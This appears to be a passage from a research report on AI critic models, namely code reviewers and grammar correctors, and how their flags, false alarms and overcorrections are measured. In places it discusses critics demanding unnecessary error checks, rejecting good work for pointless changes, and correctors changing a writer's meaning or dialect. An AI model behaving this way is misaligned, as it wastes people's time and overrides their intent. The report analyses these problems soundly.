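The programs with inserted bugs were short, averaging about 400 tokens, and 95% were no longer than 660. The critic read a single block of code, so it did not have to trace functions across files or navigate a large project. The researchers did not study bugs that arise from several distant lines together, which are hard to report by quoting one passage. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

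OpenAI's main purpose was to improve the ratings used to train ChatGPT. Different raters' mistakes partly cancel out, but a critic that influences all the raters could push their ratings in the same direction and do more harm. Several of the printed critiques, for example, ask for more error handling, such as a check that the input to an encryption function is text. If the critic habitually made this complaint and raters marked answers down for it, ChatGPT would learn to fill its programs with unnecessary checks. McAleese and colleagues recognise this risk. Measuring it directly would mean training one coding model on ratings made with the critic's help and another on ratings made without it, then comparing the programs they write. The researchers considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training.

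## Code reviewers in daily use

CriticGPT reviewed one short block of code at a time, and OpenAI paid people to read its critiques. A reviewer in daily use has to check changes to large programs, and busy developers can ignore its comments. OpenAI later built such a reviewer as part of Codex, its family of coding models. Trębacz and colleagues report that it reviews every change inside the company, and that by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside users.

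Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal to merge edits into a shared program. The request includes a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. The critic model has to find possible bugs in the change and decide which are worth a developer's time.

### What the changed lines leave out

According to Trębacz and colleagues, most earlier attempts at automatic review gave the model only the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it causes both misses and false alarms. Suppose a change makes a function return an empty result instead of an error when it can't find a customer. The new lines may look fine, but if another file still expects the error, the program will fail there, and a reviewer that sees only the diff will miss the bug. Now suppose a change uses a customer's address without first checking that the customer exists. In the diff this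 looks like a bug, but the calling code may already make the check, in which case a flag would be a false positive.

Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a real case of the second kind from GitHub, the code-hosting company. One AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another file showed that the app already handled missing products, which gave the system a reason to drop the warning.

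OpenAI tested the value of this wider context by having people judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With a default prompt and only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When the researchers gave it all of the project's files and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved the results again. The researchers don't separate the effect of reading more files, which supplies the assumptions that a diff leaves out, from the effect of running code, which lets the reviewer test a suspicion before reporting it.

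More context isn't always better, though. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a narrower critic, which looks for passwords and access keys that developers have left in their code by mistake. Many harmless strings look like keys, and GitHub found that a small snippet of code often isn't enough to tell them apart. Whole files or repositories, however, add noise, cost and delay. GitHub therefore extracts a few facts about how the program uses the string, such as whether it later passes the string to a login request. This removed 75.76% of the alerts that customers had confirmed as false, against a target of 65%.

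That test contained only false alerts, so a filter that dismissed everything would have scored 100%. GitHub says that detection stayed strong but doesn't report how many real keys the filter kept, or how the same model did when it received whole files. Still, the finding is compatible with OpenAI's. A reviewer with access to a repository can search for the places that call a changed function and read only those. The two tasks also differ, because one file is often enough to show whether a string is a key, while a change to a shared function can cause problems anywhere in the program.

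### When a flag is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues aim for comments that make the following value as large as possible:

P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

P(right) is the probability that the flag is correct, and P(wrong) is one minus that. The developer pays the cost of checking either way. A flag is worth making when the total is above zero, which happens when P(right) is greater than

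(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a missed bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, perhaps through unnecessary edits and lost trust. The reviewer should then flag a possible bug if it is more than 15/70, or 21%, confident that the bug is real. If missing the bug would waste only 6 minutes, the threshold rises to 15/16, or 94%. The table repeats the calculation with other invented times.

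| Time a correct flag saves | Threshold if a false alarm costs 10 minutes | Threshold if it costs 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 94% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 78% |
| 60 minutes | 21% | 39% |
| 10 hours | 2.5% | 5.6% |

An issue isn't worth raising if fixing it is worth less than the five minutes it takes to check, even if the reviewer is certain of it. This is a reason to leave out nitpicks, such as the example in OpenAI's post of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

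The rule works only if the reviewer's confidence is accurate. At 30% confidence, a flag on the 60-minute bug saves an average of six minutes. If such flags are right only 10% of the time, each one loses an average of eight minutes. The rule also treats every flag separately, although the tenth false alarm in a week probably does more damage than the first. By then the developer may have stopped reading the flags.

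Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025), in *uReview*, report this problem at Uber, where engineers who saw many bad comments began to ignore the reviewer. The paper divides the bad comments into two kinds: those about problems the model had invented, and those that were valid but didn't matter where they appeared, such as a complaint about slow code in a part of the program where speed is unimportant. Uber counts both kinds as false positives, though this report calls the second kind nitpicks. Checking whether a comment is true removes only the first kind.

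Uber therefore filters its comments in several ways. A second prompt gives each comment a confidence score, and the comment must reach a minimum that depends on the programming language and comment type. Another step merges comments that make the same point. The system then drops categories that developers have rarely found useful. Developers disliked comments on readability, style, minor logging changes and small gains in speed, but they valued reports of incorrect behaviour and missing error handling. Dropping a category is a rough way of estimating the "cost saved" term from past experience, and it will also remove the occasional important comment about logging.

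GitHub's assistant, Copilot, offers three levels of review that filter flags differently. The table gives GitHub's own estimates, as Help Net Security reports them.

| Level | Reviewers | Filter | Issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3 | Another AI reviewer checks the findings | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
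| Max | 8, using three models | Another AI reviewer checks the findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Balanced had the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. A separate check can keep a real bug that only one reviewer noticed, while a vote can discard it, as a majority vote did with subtle errors in proofs. Balanced found more issues than Lite with one fewer reviewer, which fits this explanation. The comparison with Max is less reliable because GitHub tested it on different data. It tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, and the other two on 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside.

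### Guessing what the developer wanted

OpenAI also uses automatic checkers to train models to write code, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that these should behave differently from the reviewer that developers see. During training, checking flags takes almost no human time because nobody has to read each one, and a false alarm only lowers the score of one attempt among many. If checking takes no time and a false alarm does as much harm as losing one minute, the rule favours flagging a bug that would waste 60 minutes at any confidence above 1.6%. A training checker can therefore over-flag to some extent, but a model trained against an over-sensitive checker may start to write overly cautious or stylised code.

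The training checker can also receive extra information about the task. If it is told that prices must be rounded down, for example, it can reject a program that rounds to the nearest cent. A deployed reviewer may have to infer from names, comments and the rest of the code whether the rounding is deliberate. In a talk on the system, Trębacz said that the developer's specific intentions are always partly missing, so the reviewer has to make "calculated guesses".

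An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much this information can help. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers took 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty code and had to submit an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently, so a plausible complaint wasn't enough. Over three attempts per bug, the model found 11 of the 21 when it reviewed the code alone and 20 when the researchers also stated the rule. When it instead tried to prove informally that the code was correct, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it.

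A full specification lists many rules, most of which the program follows, so stating only the broken rule also tells the model where to look. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much a full specification would help. Some newer Claude models could also recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code, which may have raised scores in both conditions.

Critics can miss what the user wants even when the user has approved a plan. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran et al., 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis in which the user approves a plan with criteria for success before work starts. Separate critics then check the code, the charts and the final output, and any of them can send the work back. In 522 sessions with real users, the work passed at the first attempt in 130 and after corrections in another 351.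 In the remaining 41 (7.9%), every critic approved the result but the user rejected it.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues give three reasons for these rejections. Some requests were ambiguous, so the system correctly carried out something the user hadn't meant. Some users disliked the style of the result, such as the colours of a chart. In other cases a standard method didn't suit the company's circumstances, such as the dates of its financial year. They don't say how common each reason was. Their conclusion that 7.9% is a practical floor for automated critics is too strong, because the system already asked users for missing information in 30 sessions, and asking more often might have prevented some of the misunderstandings.

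The figure also counts only the problems that users noticed. If a user accepted a report with a wrong total, it would count as a success. The researchers did not measure how often the critics rejected good work. They suggest that wrong rejections correct themselves because later attempts move towards approval, but a critic that rejects work for lacking a pointless change will also approve it once the change is made.

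Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied files where a reviewer mostly has to judge intent. These files contain written instructions for coding agents, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. No compiler or test can determine whether such an instruction is necessary or out of date. The researchers collected 1,962 concerns from real reviews, and two people checked each one. Three AI products then reviewed the same pull requests with access to the full repository and found between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns.

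This is far below the results on ordinary code, and brevity can't explain it. There were about four concerns per pull request, so a reviewer that made just one correct comment on each would have found roughly a quarter of them. But the test was hard for other reasons. Most changes to instruction files arrive inside larger pull requests, so the products may have commented on the code instead. The researchers also switched off web access so that the products couldn't look up the answers, although the human checkers could search the web. For example, one instruction called for a version of the Go programming language that didn't exist yet, which a reviewer may not be able to tell from the repository alone.

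### What an edit proves

Researchers can judge flags by developers' reactions instead of hiring experts, who often struggle with the task. Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they weren't responsible for. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) notes that industry studies commonly measure whether a comment leads to a change in the code.

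OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. The lower rate could mean that more of the flags on Codex's code were wrong or trivial, or that developers take less trouble over code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests may differ in other ways.

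These rates don't measure precision, because developers ignore some correct flags and act on some wrong ones. If they act on 60% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones, an edit rate of 53% would mean that a little over 80% of the flags were right. If they act on 90% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones, the same edit rate would mean that just under half were right.

A developer may act on a wrong flag because adding a harmless but unnecessary check is quicker than arguing, or because the false claim is convincing. Developers at OpenAI often make the edits with help from Codex, the same tool that flagged the code. An ignored flag may still be correct, since the developer may plan to fix the problem later or may not have time to investigate. Trębacz said that more than once she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found only after an hour's investigation that it was right.

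Edit rates also don't measure missed bugs. Codex both writes and reviews the code, so it may miss some of its own errors for the same reason it made them.

Uber reports that its developers addressed 65% of its AI reviewer's comments. To measure this, it runs the reviewer five more times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed if no run repeats it, without checking for an edit. This works well for problems the reviewer reliably flags. But if the reviewer raises a particular false alarm in only 20% of runs, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five runs omit it, even if the developer changed nothing. The method will therefore count some of the reviewer's least reliable comments as addressed.

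Roy Choudhary and colleagues compare the 65% with 51% for human reviewers. The human figure comes from internal audits and counts comments that the code's author considered bugs and addressed, so the two figures are measured differently. Engineers who chose to rate the AI comments marked 75% of them as useful.

Where a company requires developers to respond to flags, an edit is even weaker evidence that the flag was right. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese news report, describes the process used by the Anthropic team that develops Claude Code. Nobody can merge a change until its author has fixed every flagged issue or closed the flag with a reason, so a small unnecessary edit may be the easiest way to get the change merged. The team also tracks the share of merged changes it later has to undo. From June to September 2026, that share fell by more than 40% while the number of merged changes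 more than doubled. The share of undone changes is a better measure of real problems than edits are, but the team has many other checks, so the fall can't be credited to the reviewer alone.

### Bugs missing from the answer key

When a reviewer finds a real bug that is missing from the list of known bugs, the reviewer's recall does not rise, and the find counts as a false positive if scoring is mechanical, as in Song's experiment. A later version of the reviewer that finds more unlisted bugs can therefore have lower measured precision.

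A test's list of bugs can omit many real ones. While looking for the 21 listed bugs in Anthropic's experiment, the models reported 316 others that a language-model judge accepted as real. Maintainers had already fixed or already knew about 189 of them, which supports many of the judge's decisions, and Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127. Scoring the models only against the original 21 would have counted all 316 as mistakes.

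OpenAI acknowledges this limit in one of its own tests. Trębacz and colleagues took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and varied how much computation a newer reviewer could use to find them again. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. The test could not count any additional problems the newer reviewer found. Since every problem came from a similar reviewer, the set also left out whatever such reviewers tend to miss, so the measured recall is probably too high.

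The newer reviewer consistently found more of the known problems in human-written code than in code by Codex, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the researchers reduced the computation. This is less reassuring than the similar edit rates. The reviewer and Codex may share misconceptions, or the problems in Codex's code may be harder to find.

ReviewBench, GitHub's public test of code reviewers, is meant to give credit for valid issues that aren't on its list of known ones. It uses 219 pull requests from 187 repositories. As Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) explains, GitHub collected the known issues from human reviews, later corrections, analysis tools and AI models, then assessed them against a common set of criteria. One group of scores counts only flags that match this list. For a second group, an AI judge decides whether each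 additional flag is valid. GitHub compares systems mainly by recall against the fixed list, which limits the effect of the judge's mistakes but gives no credit for new finds.

Even matching a flag to a known bug takes judgement, since two reviewers can describe the same bug in different words. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for reviews that go through several rounds, found that older automatic scores, which compare wording, undercounted valid comments. Scores from language models were much closer to the assessments of four senior developers who examined a sample.

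### Reviewing the Linux kernel

Most of these figures come from companies assessing their own products. In 2026, Linux kernel developers argued about an AI reviewer called Sashiko on the public mailing lists where they discuss changes. Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, developed it with colleagues, and the Linux Foundation now owns the project.

Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, reports a test of Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs that developers had fixed after the faulty code was accepted. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of them. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, so the set contains the kind of natural error that the tests of CriticGPT lacked, though only bugs that somebody eventually found. Gushchin adds that some of them, including certain performance problems, may be impossible to find by reading the code.

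He had no comparable figure for false positives. From reading the reviews, he judged that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised too many minor points. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require a set of changes known to be error-free, and Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintains part of the kernel's memory-management code, doubted in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026) that the kernel had any. He estimated that about half of Sashiko's comments on one of his sets of changes were noise, yet he had fixed several real bugs because of them. ETN's *Tekoäly tarkistaa nyt Linux-ytimen koodia*, a Finnish news report, gives the developers' preliminary estimate that fewer than 20% of the flags are false alarms, and that many of those are debatable.

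People disagree partly because they count different things, so both sides could be right about the same reviews. According to Exelbierd (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, the senior maintainer Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, and Stoakes objected that this was the rate per review, not per comment. Exelbierd extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If 60% of reviews with findings contain at least one real bug, the share of findings that are correct could be as low as 26%, if each of those reviews has only one correct finding, or as high as 82%, if the only wrong findings are one in each of the other reviews.

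Exelbierd also found that about 9% of the findings concerned bugs that were already in the kernel before the change, a side effect of reading beyond the diff. These were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up an average of 28% of the text. The true share may be higher, because the analysis searched for phrases such as "pre-existing". pm215 (2026), in *does this undercount "complains about existing problem" ?*, points to a review that was entirely about old problems but didn't label them as such. Even a correct flag of this kind may annoy the person who receives it, because they seem responsible for a bug they didn't write. Anthropic's reviewer marks these flags "Pre-existing", although InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer at Anthropic that spent most of its effort on existing code.

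In his exchange with Stoakes, Gushchin suggested sending every comment to the author of a change but alerting maintainers only to serious bugs. This follows from the expected-value rule, because maintainers are scarcer and each reads many people's changes, so wasting their time on an unnecessary flag does more harm. He also said that another kernel developer, Chris Mason, had written the prompts behind Sashiko to avoid false positives, even though this meant missing real problems, and was now relaxing the prompts.

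Different groups of kernel developers made different decisions about the reviews. Tso (2026) reports in *Re: Stop false review statements* that the developers of the ext4 file system first sent the reviews only to authors and the maintainer. They then decided that false positives were rare enough to have the reviews sent to their whole mailing list. Another developer in the same discussion, *Stop false review statements*, complained of numerous false positives and misleading comments. Both developers chose to write in and work on different parts of the kernel, so their opinions don't establish an overall error rate.

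A reviewer's convincing false alarms could also lead developers to introduce new bugs, a danger that neither recall nor precision measures. In a thread with Paf (2026), *False positive identification rate*, a reader of the Linux news site LWN argued that a reviewer could find half of all bugs and still make the code worse in this way. Paf, who used the tool, replied that he had yet to see it insist on a fix and be wrong. Correct flags can also mislead developers. In *Neat*, calvinowens (2026) says that Sashiko found a real problem in his code but then proposed confusing solutions, and that he let them confuse him.

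## Grammar correction and the writer's intended meaning

In this report's terms, a grammar corrector is a critic model whose flags are edits, each of which marks an error and proposes a replacement. Which words are mistakes depends partly on what the writer meant, and the corrector often has only a single sentence to judge that from. A code reviewer that doesn't know what the developer wanted can at least read the rest of the program and run it, but a grammar corrector has nothing to run.

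### Training and scoring a corrector

Most correctors learn from pairs of sentences, the writer's original and an annotator's correction. Many treat the task as translation from faulty to correct language, while others choose an edit for each word. Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Grammatical Error Correction*, that the largest high-quality public collections have only about 50,000 pairs. Developers therefore also insert errors into correct text. They drop prepositions or scramble letters by rule, or train a model on the pairs in reverse to turn correct sentences into faulty ones.

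To score a corrector, a program aligns the original sentence with the corrector's output and lists the edits. It does the same with an annotator's corrected version, called the reference, and compares the two lists. In one of the survey's examples, the reference is "I like to ride a bicycle" and the system returns "I like to drive the bicycle". The system correctly changes the verb to "like", but it fails to change "drive" to "ride" (a false negative) and wrongly changes "a" to "the" (a false positive). Its precision and recall are both 50%.

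A system's score can depend on how the scoring program divides its changes into edits. Turning "has eating" into "was eaten" could be one edit or two, so a system might lose credit for a right answer that the reference divides differently. A common scorer called MaxMatch tries the possible divisions and uses the one that best matches the reference. This doesn't help a system that makes a valid correction the reference doesn't include. If the reference corrects "I like kiss you" to "I like kissing you" and the system writes "I like to kiss you", the scorer counts both a false positive and a false negative.

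The usual overall score is F0.5, which combines precision P and recall R:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

A corrector with precision 0.6 and recall 0.4 has an F0.5 score of 0.55, while one with precision 0.4 and recall 0.6 scores 0.43. F1 would give both of them 0.48. In terms of true positives (TP), missed errors (FN) and false positives (FP), F0.5 is 1.25TP / (1.25TP + 0.25FN + FP), so a false positive lowers the score as much as four missed errors. Researchers chose this weighting because they generally think it matters more for a corrector to be right than to find every error.

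### When the words do not settle the matter

Bryant and colleagues give two sentences that may or may not contain an error. An annotator who reads "I like the ice cream" alone will probably delete "the", because people who like ice cream in general say "I like ice cream". But if the writer has just compared two desserts on a menu, "the" is correct. "I sat in the talk" looks like a mistake for "I sat in on the talk", meaning the writer attended it. But if the writer has just explained that the room was too full and many people had to stand, the sentence may mean "I got a seat at the talk".

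A corrector that reads one sentence at a time gets the same five words in both situations, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. More training can't solve this. Suppose annotators who have read the whole essay delete "the" from 80 of 100 such sentences. The sentence-level corrector is most accurate if it deletes "the" every time, but 20 of its 100 edits will still be wrong.

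Other sentences certainly contain an error, but the right correction isn't clear from the text. "This books" could be "this book" or "these books", depending on whether the writer means one book or several. Sometimes an error is noticeable only when sentences are read together. "Kim fell. Sandy pushed him." is grammatical, but if the push caused the fall, the second sentence should be "Sandy had pushed him."

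### Four kinds of overcorrection

Researchers call it overcorrection when a system changes text that it should have left alone. The term covers four different problems.

The most serious error in grammar correction is changing the writer's meaning. *On the (In)Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Chinese Text Correction* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a faulty Chinese sentence that was supposed to mean that all of a child's interests were related to the parents' interests. A large language model's correction was fluent, but it meant that none of them were.

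A corrector may also rewrite grammatical wording to improve its style. A learner in the survey writes, "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience." The sentence needs "to explain" and "parts of". Replacing "explain to you" with "tell you about" makes it more natural, but the original wording was grammatical. Annotators for most collections of corrected text are told to make only the smallest changes needed for a sentence to be grammatical, so this edit counts as a false positive. Bryant and colleagues still consider fluent corrections more desirable. Such corrections may suit a job applicant better than a teacher marking grammar.

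Some edits impose another dialect or genre. In an example from *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026), a model changes "travelling" to "traveling", replacing a correct British spelling with an American one. It also changes "can not" to "can't", a contraction that would be out of place in some formal writing.

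Finally, an edit may be a good correction that the references don't include, such as "to kiss" in the earlier example. The evaluation then wrongly counts it as an error, though the edit does the writer no harm.

F0.5 treats all four kinds of false positive the same. A system that often reverses the writer's meaning can get the same score as one that often chooses a synonym missing from the reference corrections, so low precision doesn't indicate how much harm the false positives would do.

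### How far annotators disagree

For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) had ten annotators each correct the same 50 student essays. One sentence was "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today." Nine of the annotators produced eight different versions between them. The corrections included "plays a vital role", "plays a vitally important role" and "is playing a vital important role", and one annotator left the sentence unchanged. If that annotator's version were the only reference, every edit the others made would be a false positive.

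Ten annotators averaged an F0.5 of about 73% when each was scored against the other nine. *Near Human-Level Performance in Grammatical Error Correction with Hybrid Machine Translation* (2018) reports a system that almost matched this average, but with higher precision and lower recall than people. The paper warns that such a system might still miss obvious errors.

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, estimated how many valid corrections a sentence has. They asked crowd workers to correct 52 learner sentences of at most 15 words, changing only what was necessary. They then applied a statistical method developed for estimating how many variants a gene has, including undiscovered ones. The estimate was about 1,350 corrections per sentence. Most of these are very rare:

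| Corrections that an annotator would choose | Average number per sentence | Share of all annotators' choices |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of the time | 1.35 | 37% |
| More than 1% of the time | 8.72 | 58% |
| More than 0.1% of the time | 74.34 | 75% |
| At all | 1,351 | 100% |

Other workers who judged the corrections accepted even the rarest ones 78% of the time, so most of the variety seems genuine, though some of it is carelessness.

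Choshen and Abend then calculated the score of an imaginary perfect corrector, which always gives a valid correction and picks each one as often as people do. With two references per sentence, its F0.5 was only 0.42. With twenty, its output exactly matched one of them about half the time, and by then each further reference added only 0.4 percentage points. Even when they compared only which words had changed, and not the replacements, the corrector matched in just 54% of cases with ten references, so people also differ over where the errors are.

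Two real systems scored higher than the imaginary perfect corrector. This can happen because the perfect corrector often chooses rare corrections, as people do, while a real system can stick to the most common ones and leave difficult phrases alone. Choshen and Abend show why scoring against few references encourages this. Suppose a system is 80% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of correcting it validly, but the references contain only 30% of valid corrections. An edit has an 18% chance of matching a reference (0.6 × 0.3), while leaving the phrase alone has a 20% chance of being right. The system therefore scores better by leaving the phrase alone, even though its correction would usually be valid. F0.5 strengthens this incentive because it penalises a wrong edit more than a missed one.

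Other researchers have let people judge the system's edits directly. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes a competition in which teams could propose alternative answers after seeing the references, and the original annotator decided which to accept. Rozovskaya and Roth (2021), in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, used references that annotators made by correcting the system's output instead of the original sentence. Scores rose by 20 to 40 points. Some of this rise may come from annotators accepting wording that they would have changed if they had corrected the original sentence, but the rise is large enough to suggest that many apparent false positives are valid corrections.

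*ErAConD* (2021), a collection of corrected conversations, separates disagreement about preferences from disagreement about errors. The annotators corrected the same conversations independently and then judged each other's corrections. Two people can write different corrections and still accept both. The annotators also noted any change that seemed to alter the meaning, so that the researchers could remove it.

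Bryant and colleagues cite a study in which people's ratings of whole systems correlated at 0.9 or more, but their ratings of individual sentences correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6. A test can therefore rank two correctors reliably but still be a poor guide to whether a particular edit is an error.

### Dialects and second-language writing

A corrector may treat expressions that are uncommon in its training data as mistakes. Li and colleagues found that language models sometimes replaced an unusual but correct expression with a more familiar one. In one case, a model changed a correct Chinese phrase about making friends into one about talking to them. People who write in a dialect or a second language use many unusual but acceptable expressions, so they probably get more false flags of this kind. The results of these experiments don't include false-alarm rates by dialect or first language, so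 the size of the difference is unknown.

Published precision figures can't show whether a model wrongly flags one group's writing more often than another's. With its ordinary output, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 52.3% on BEA-2019, which is mostly learners' writing, and 19.8% on CWEB-G, which contains web pages by native speakers. The web pages contain fewer errors, which lowers precision even at the same false-alarm rate, so the difference doesn't show that the model treats native speakers worse. A fair comparison would use the number of wrong flags per thousand correct words in each group's writing.

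Researchers could measure how often a critic model wrongly flags dialect usage by collecting passages in several varieties of English and having speakers of each variety confirm that they are correct. Every flag would then be a false positive by the writer's own standard. Pairs of sentences that differ only in a dialect feature, such as "travelling" and "traveling", would show whether that feature caused the flag. Bryant and colleagues note that changing "dreamed" to "dreamt" may suit a British text but would be wrong in an American one.

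False flags may also do more harm to second-language writers, who are less able to recognise them. A native speaker will usually reject an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a learner may assume the edit is right. But Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, argue that recall matters in teaching, because students need to become aware of their mistakes. F0.5 may therefore favour correctors that are too cautious for a classroom, although a teacher would still want someone to check the extra flags from a less cautious one.

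### Two verdicts on the language models of 2023

Early experiments with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, seemed to contradict each other. Li and colleagues tested it on Chinese sentences written by language learners and compared its edits with reference corrections. On one collection, GPT-3.5 had 20.4% precision and 32.4% recall, while a smaller model trained for the task had 38.9% and 28.0%. GPT-3.5 made slightly more of the reference corrections, but a much larger share of its edits matched none of them, even though the prompt told it to change as little as possible.

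Human evaluation of the outputs on the same collection gave different results. The table shows the percentage of sentences that had no grammatical errors left, that kept the meaning of the reference, and that met both criteria.

| Corrector | No errors left | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that predicts edits | 40.3 | 85.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples in the prompt | 66.4 | 57.1 | 33.6 |
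| GPT-3.5, two examples in the prompt | 62.2 | 63.0 | 38.7 |

The small model and GPT-3.5 were about equally likely to produce a good sentence, but the small model left more errors in place, while GPT-3.5 changed the meaning more often. Changes in meaning are harder for a writer to notice because the corrected sentence reads well.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about English. They had GPT-3.5 correct 500 sentences from a standard test of learner essays. Human judges accepted 92.4% of the outputs as grammatical and faithful to the original meaning, or 94.6% when the prompt included examples. Because the judges could accept stylistic changes and valid corrections missing from the references, the result suggests that such edits account for many of the model's apparent errors in English.

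Neither study asked the writers what they had meant. Li and colleagues' judges compared the output with a reference, so if the annotator had misunderstood the writer, a correction with the same error would pass. A judge would probably also say that "I like ice cream" keeps the meaning of "I like the ice cream", without knowing whether the writer meant a particular ice cream or ice cream in general.

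### Overcorrecting on purpose, then filtering

Small trained correctors tend to miss errors, while prompted language models tend to change too much. In September 2025, Park and colleagues combined the two. They first told GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can" and removed an instruction to keep the sentence's structure. These changes raised recall by three or four percentage points and lowered precision by four or five, compared with the original prompt.

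T5, a smaller model with 770 million parameters in its larger version, then took the original sentence and the overcorrected one as input and produced the final version. The researchers trained it on two kinds of target. The first was the annotator's reference, which teaches the model to undo bad edits and to correct errors that GPT-3.5 missed. The second, which they call the recovered target, keeps only the GPT-3.5 edits that match the reference and restores the original wording everywhere else, so it mainly teaches the model to undo edits.

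The table gives precision and recall in percent on two standard tests, BEA-2019 and CoNLL-2014.

| Stage or training target | BEA precision | BEA recall | CoNLL precision | CoNLL recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 after deliberate overcorrection | 51.9 | 69.4 | 55.1 | 57.9 |
| T5 trained on references | 73.9 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 55.1 |
| T5 trained on recovered targets | 78.2 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 |
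| T5 trained on both | 78.0 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 51.9 |

On BEA-2019, training on both targets cut the share of unmatched edits from 48% to 22% and lowered recall by less than two points. The final F0.5 of 75.7% was higher than those of the individual small correctors in the comparison. On CoNLL-2014, recall fell by six points and several of those correctors had a higher F0.5.

Prompted language models did badly as the filter. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo the overcorrected sentence and a more cautious correction, with the differences marked, and asked them for the best version. Recall rose, but precision fell and the overall score got worse. The models evidently added edits, although the researchers wanted fewer. These are older models, so newer ones may follow the instruction better.

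The trained filter learns which edits annotators usually make, not what a writer meant. If GPT-3.5 wrote "to kiss" and the reference had "kissing", the recovered target would restore the original error. The filter therefore learns to remove some valid corrections along with the bad ones. Park and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well 50 outputs preserved the meaning, and the average was 4.98 out of 5. This makes obvious changes of meaning unlikely, but GPT-4.1 had no more access to the writers' intentions than the corrector did.

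### Voting over edits

Goto and colleagues' method, from May 2026, needs no training. It has four steps:

1. Ask one language model for eight corrections of the same sentence, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Align each correction with the original and list its edits.
3. Count how many of the eight lists contain each edit.
4. Apply only the edits that reach a minimum count, which the researchers choose for each collection using separate development data.

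They reason that a missing article has few possible corrections, so the samples should agree on it, while a sentence can be made more elegant in many ways. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B, edits that appeared in more samples tended to match the references more often.

The next table compares voting with the model's single most likely output. CWEB-G is the collection of web pages with few errors.

| Model and test | Precision, single output | Recall, single output | Precision, voting | Recall, voting | Votes needed |
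|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, CWEB-G | 29.4 | 63.9 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CWEB-G | 19.8 | 61.5 | 37.9 | 33.1 | 8 |
| Qwen3 8B, CWEB-G | 36.0 | 53.5 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019 | 58.4 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 60.3 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BEA-2019 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B, BEA-2019 | 54.8 | 62.9 | 73.8 | 53.7 | 7 |

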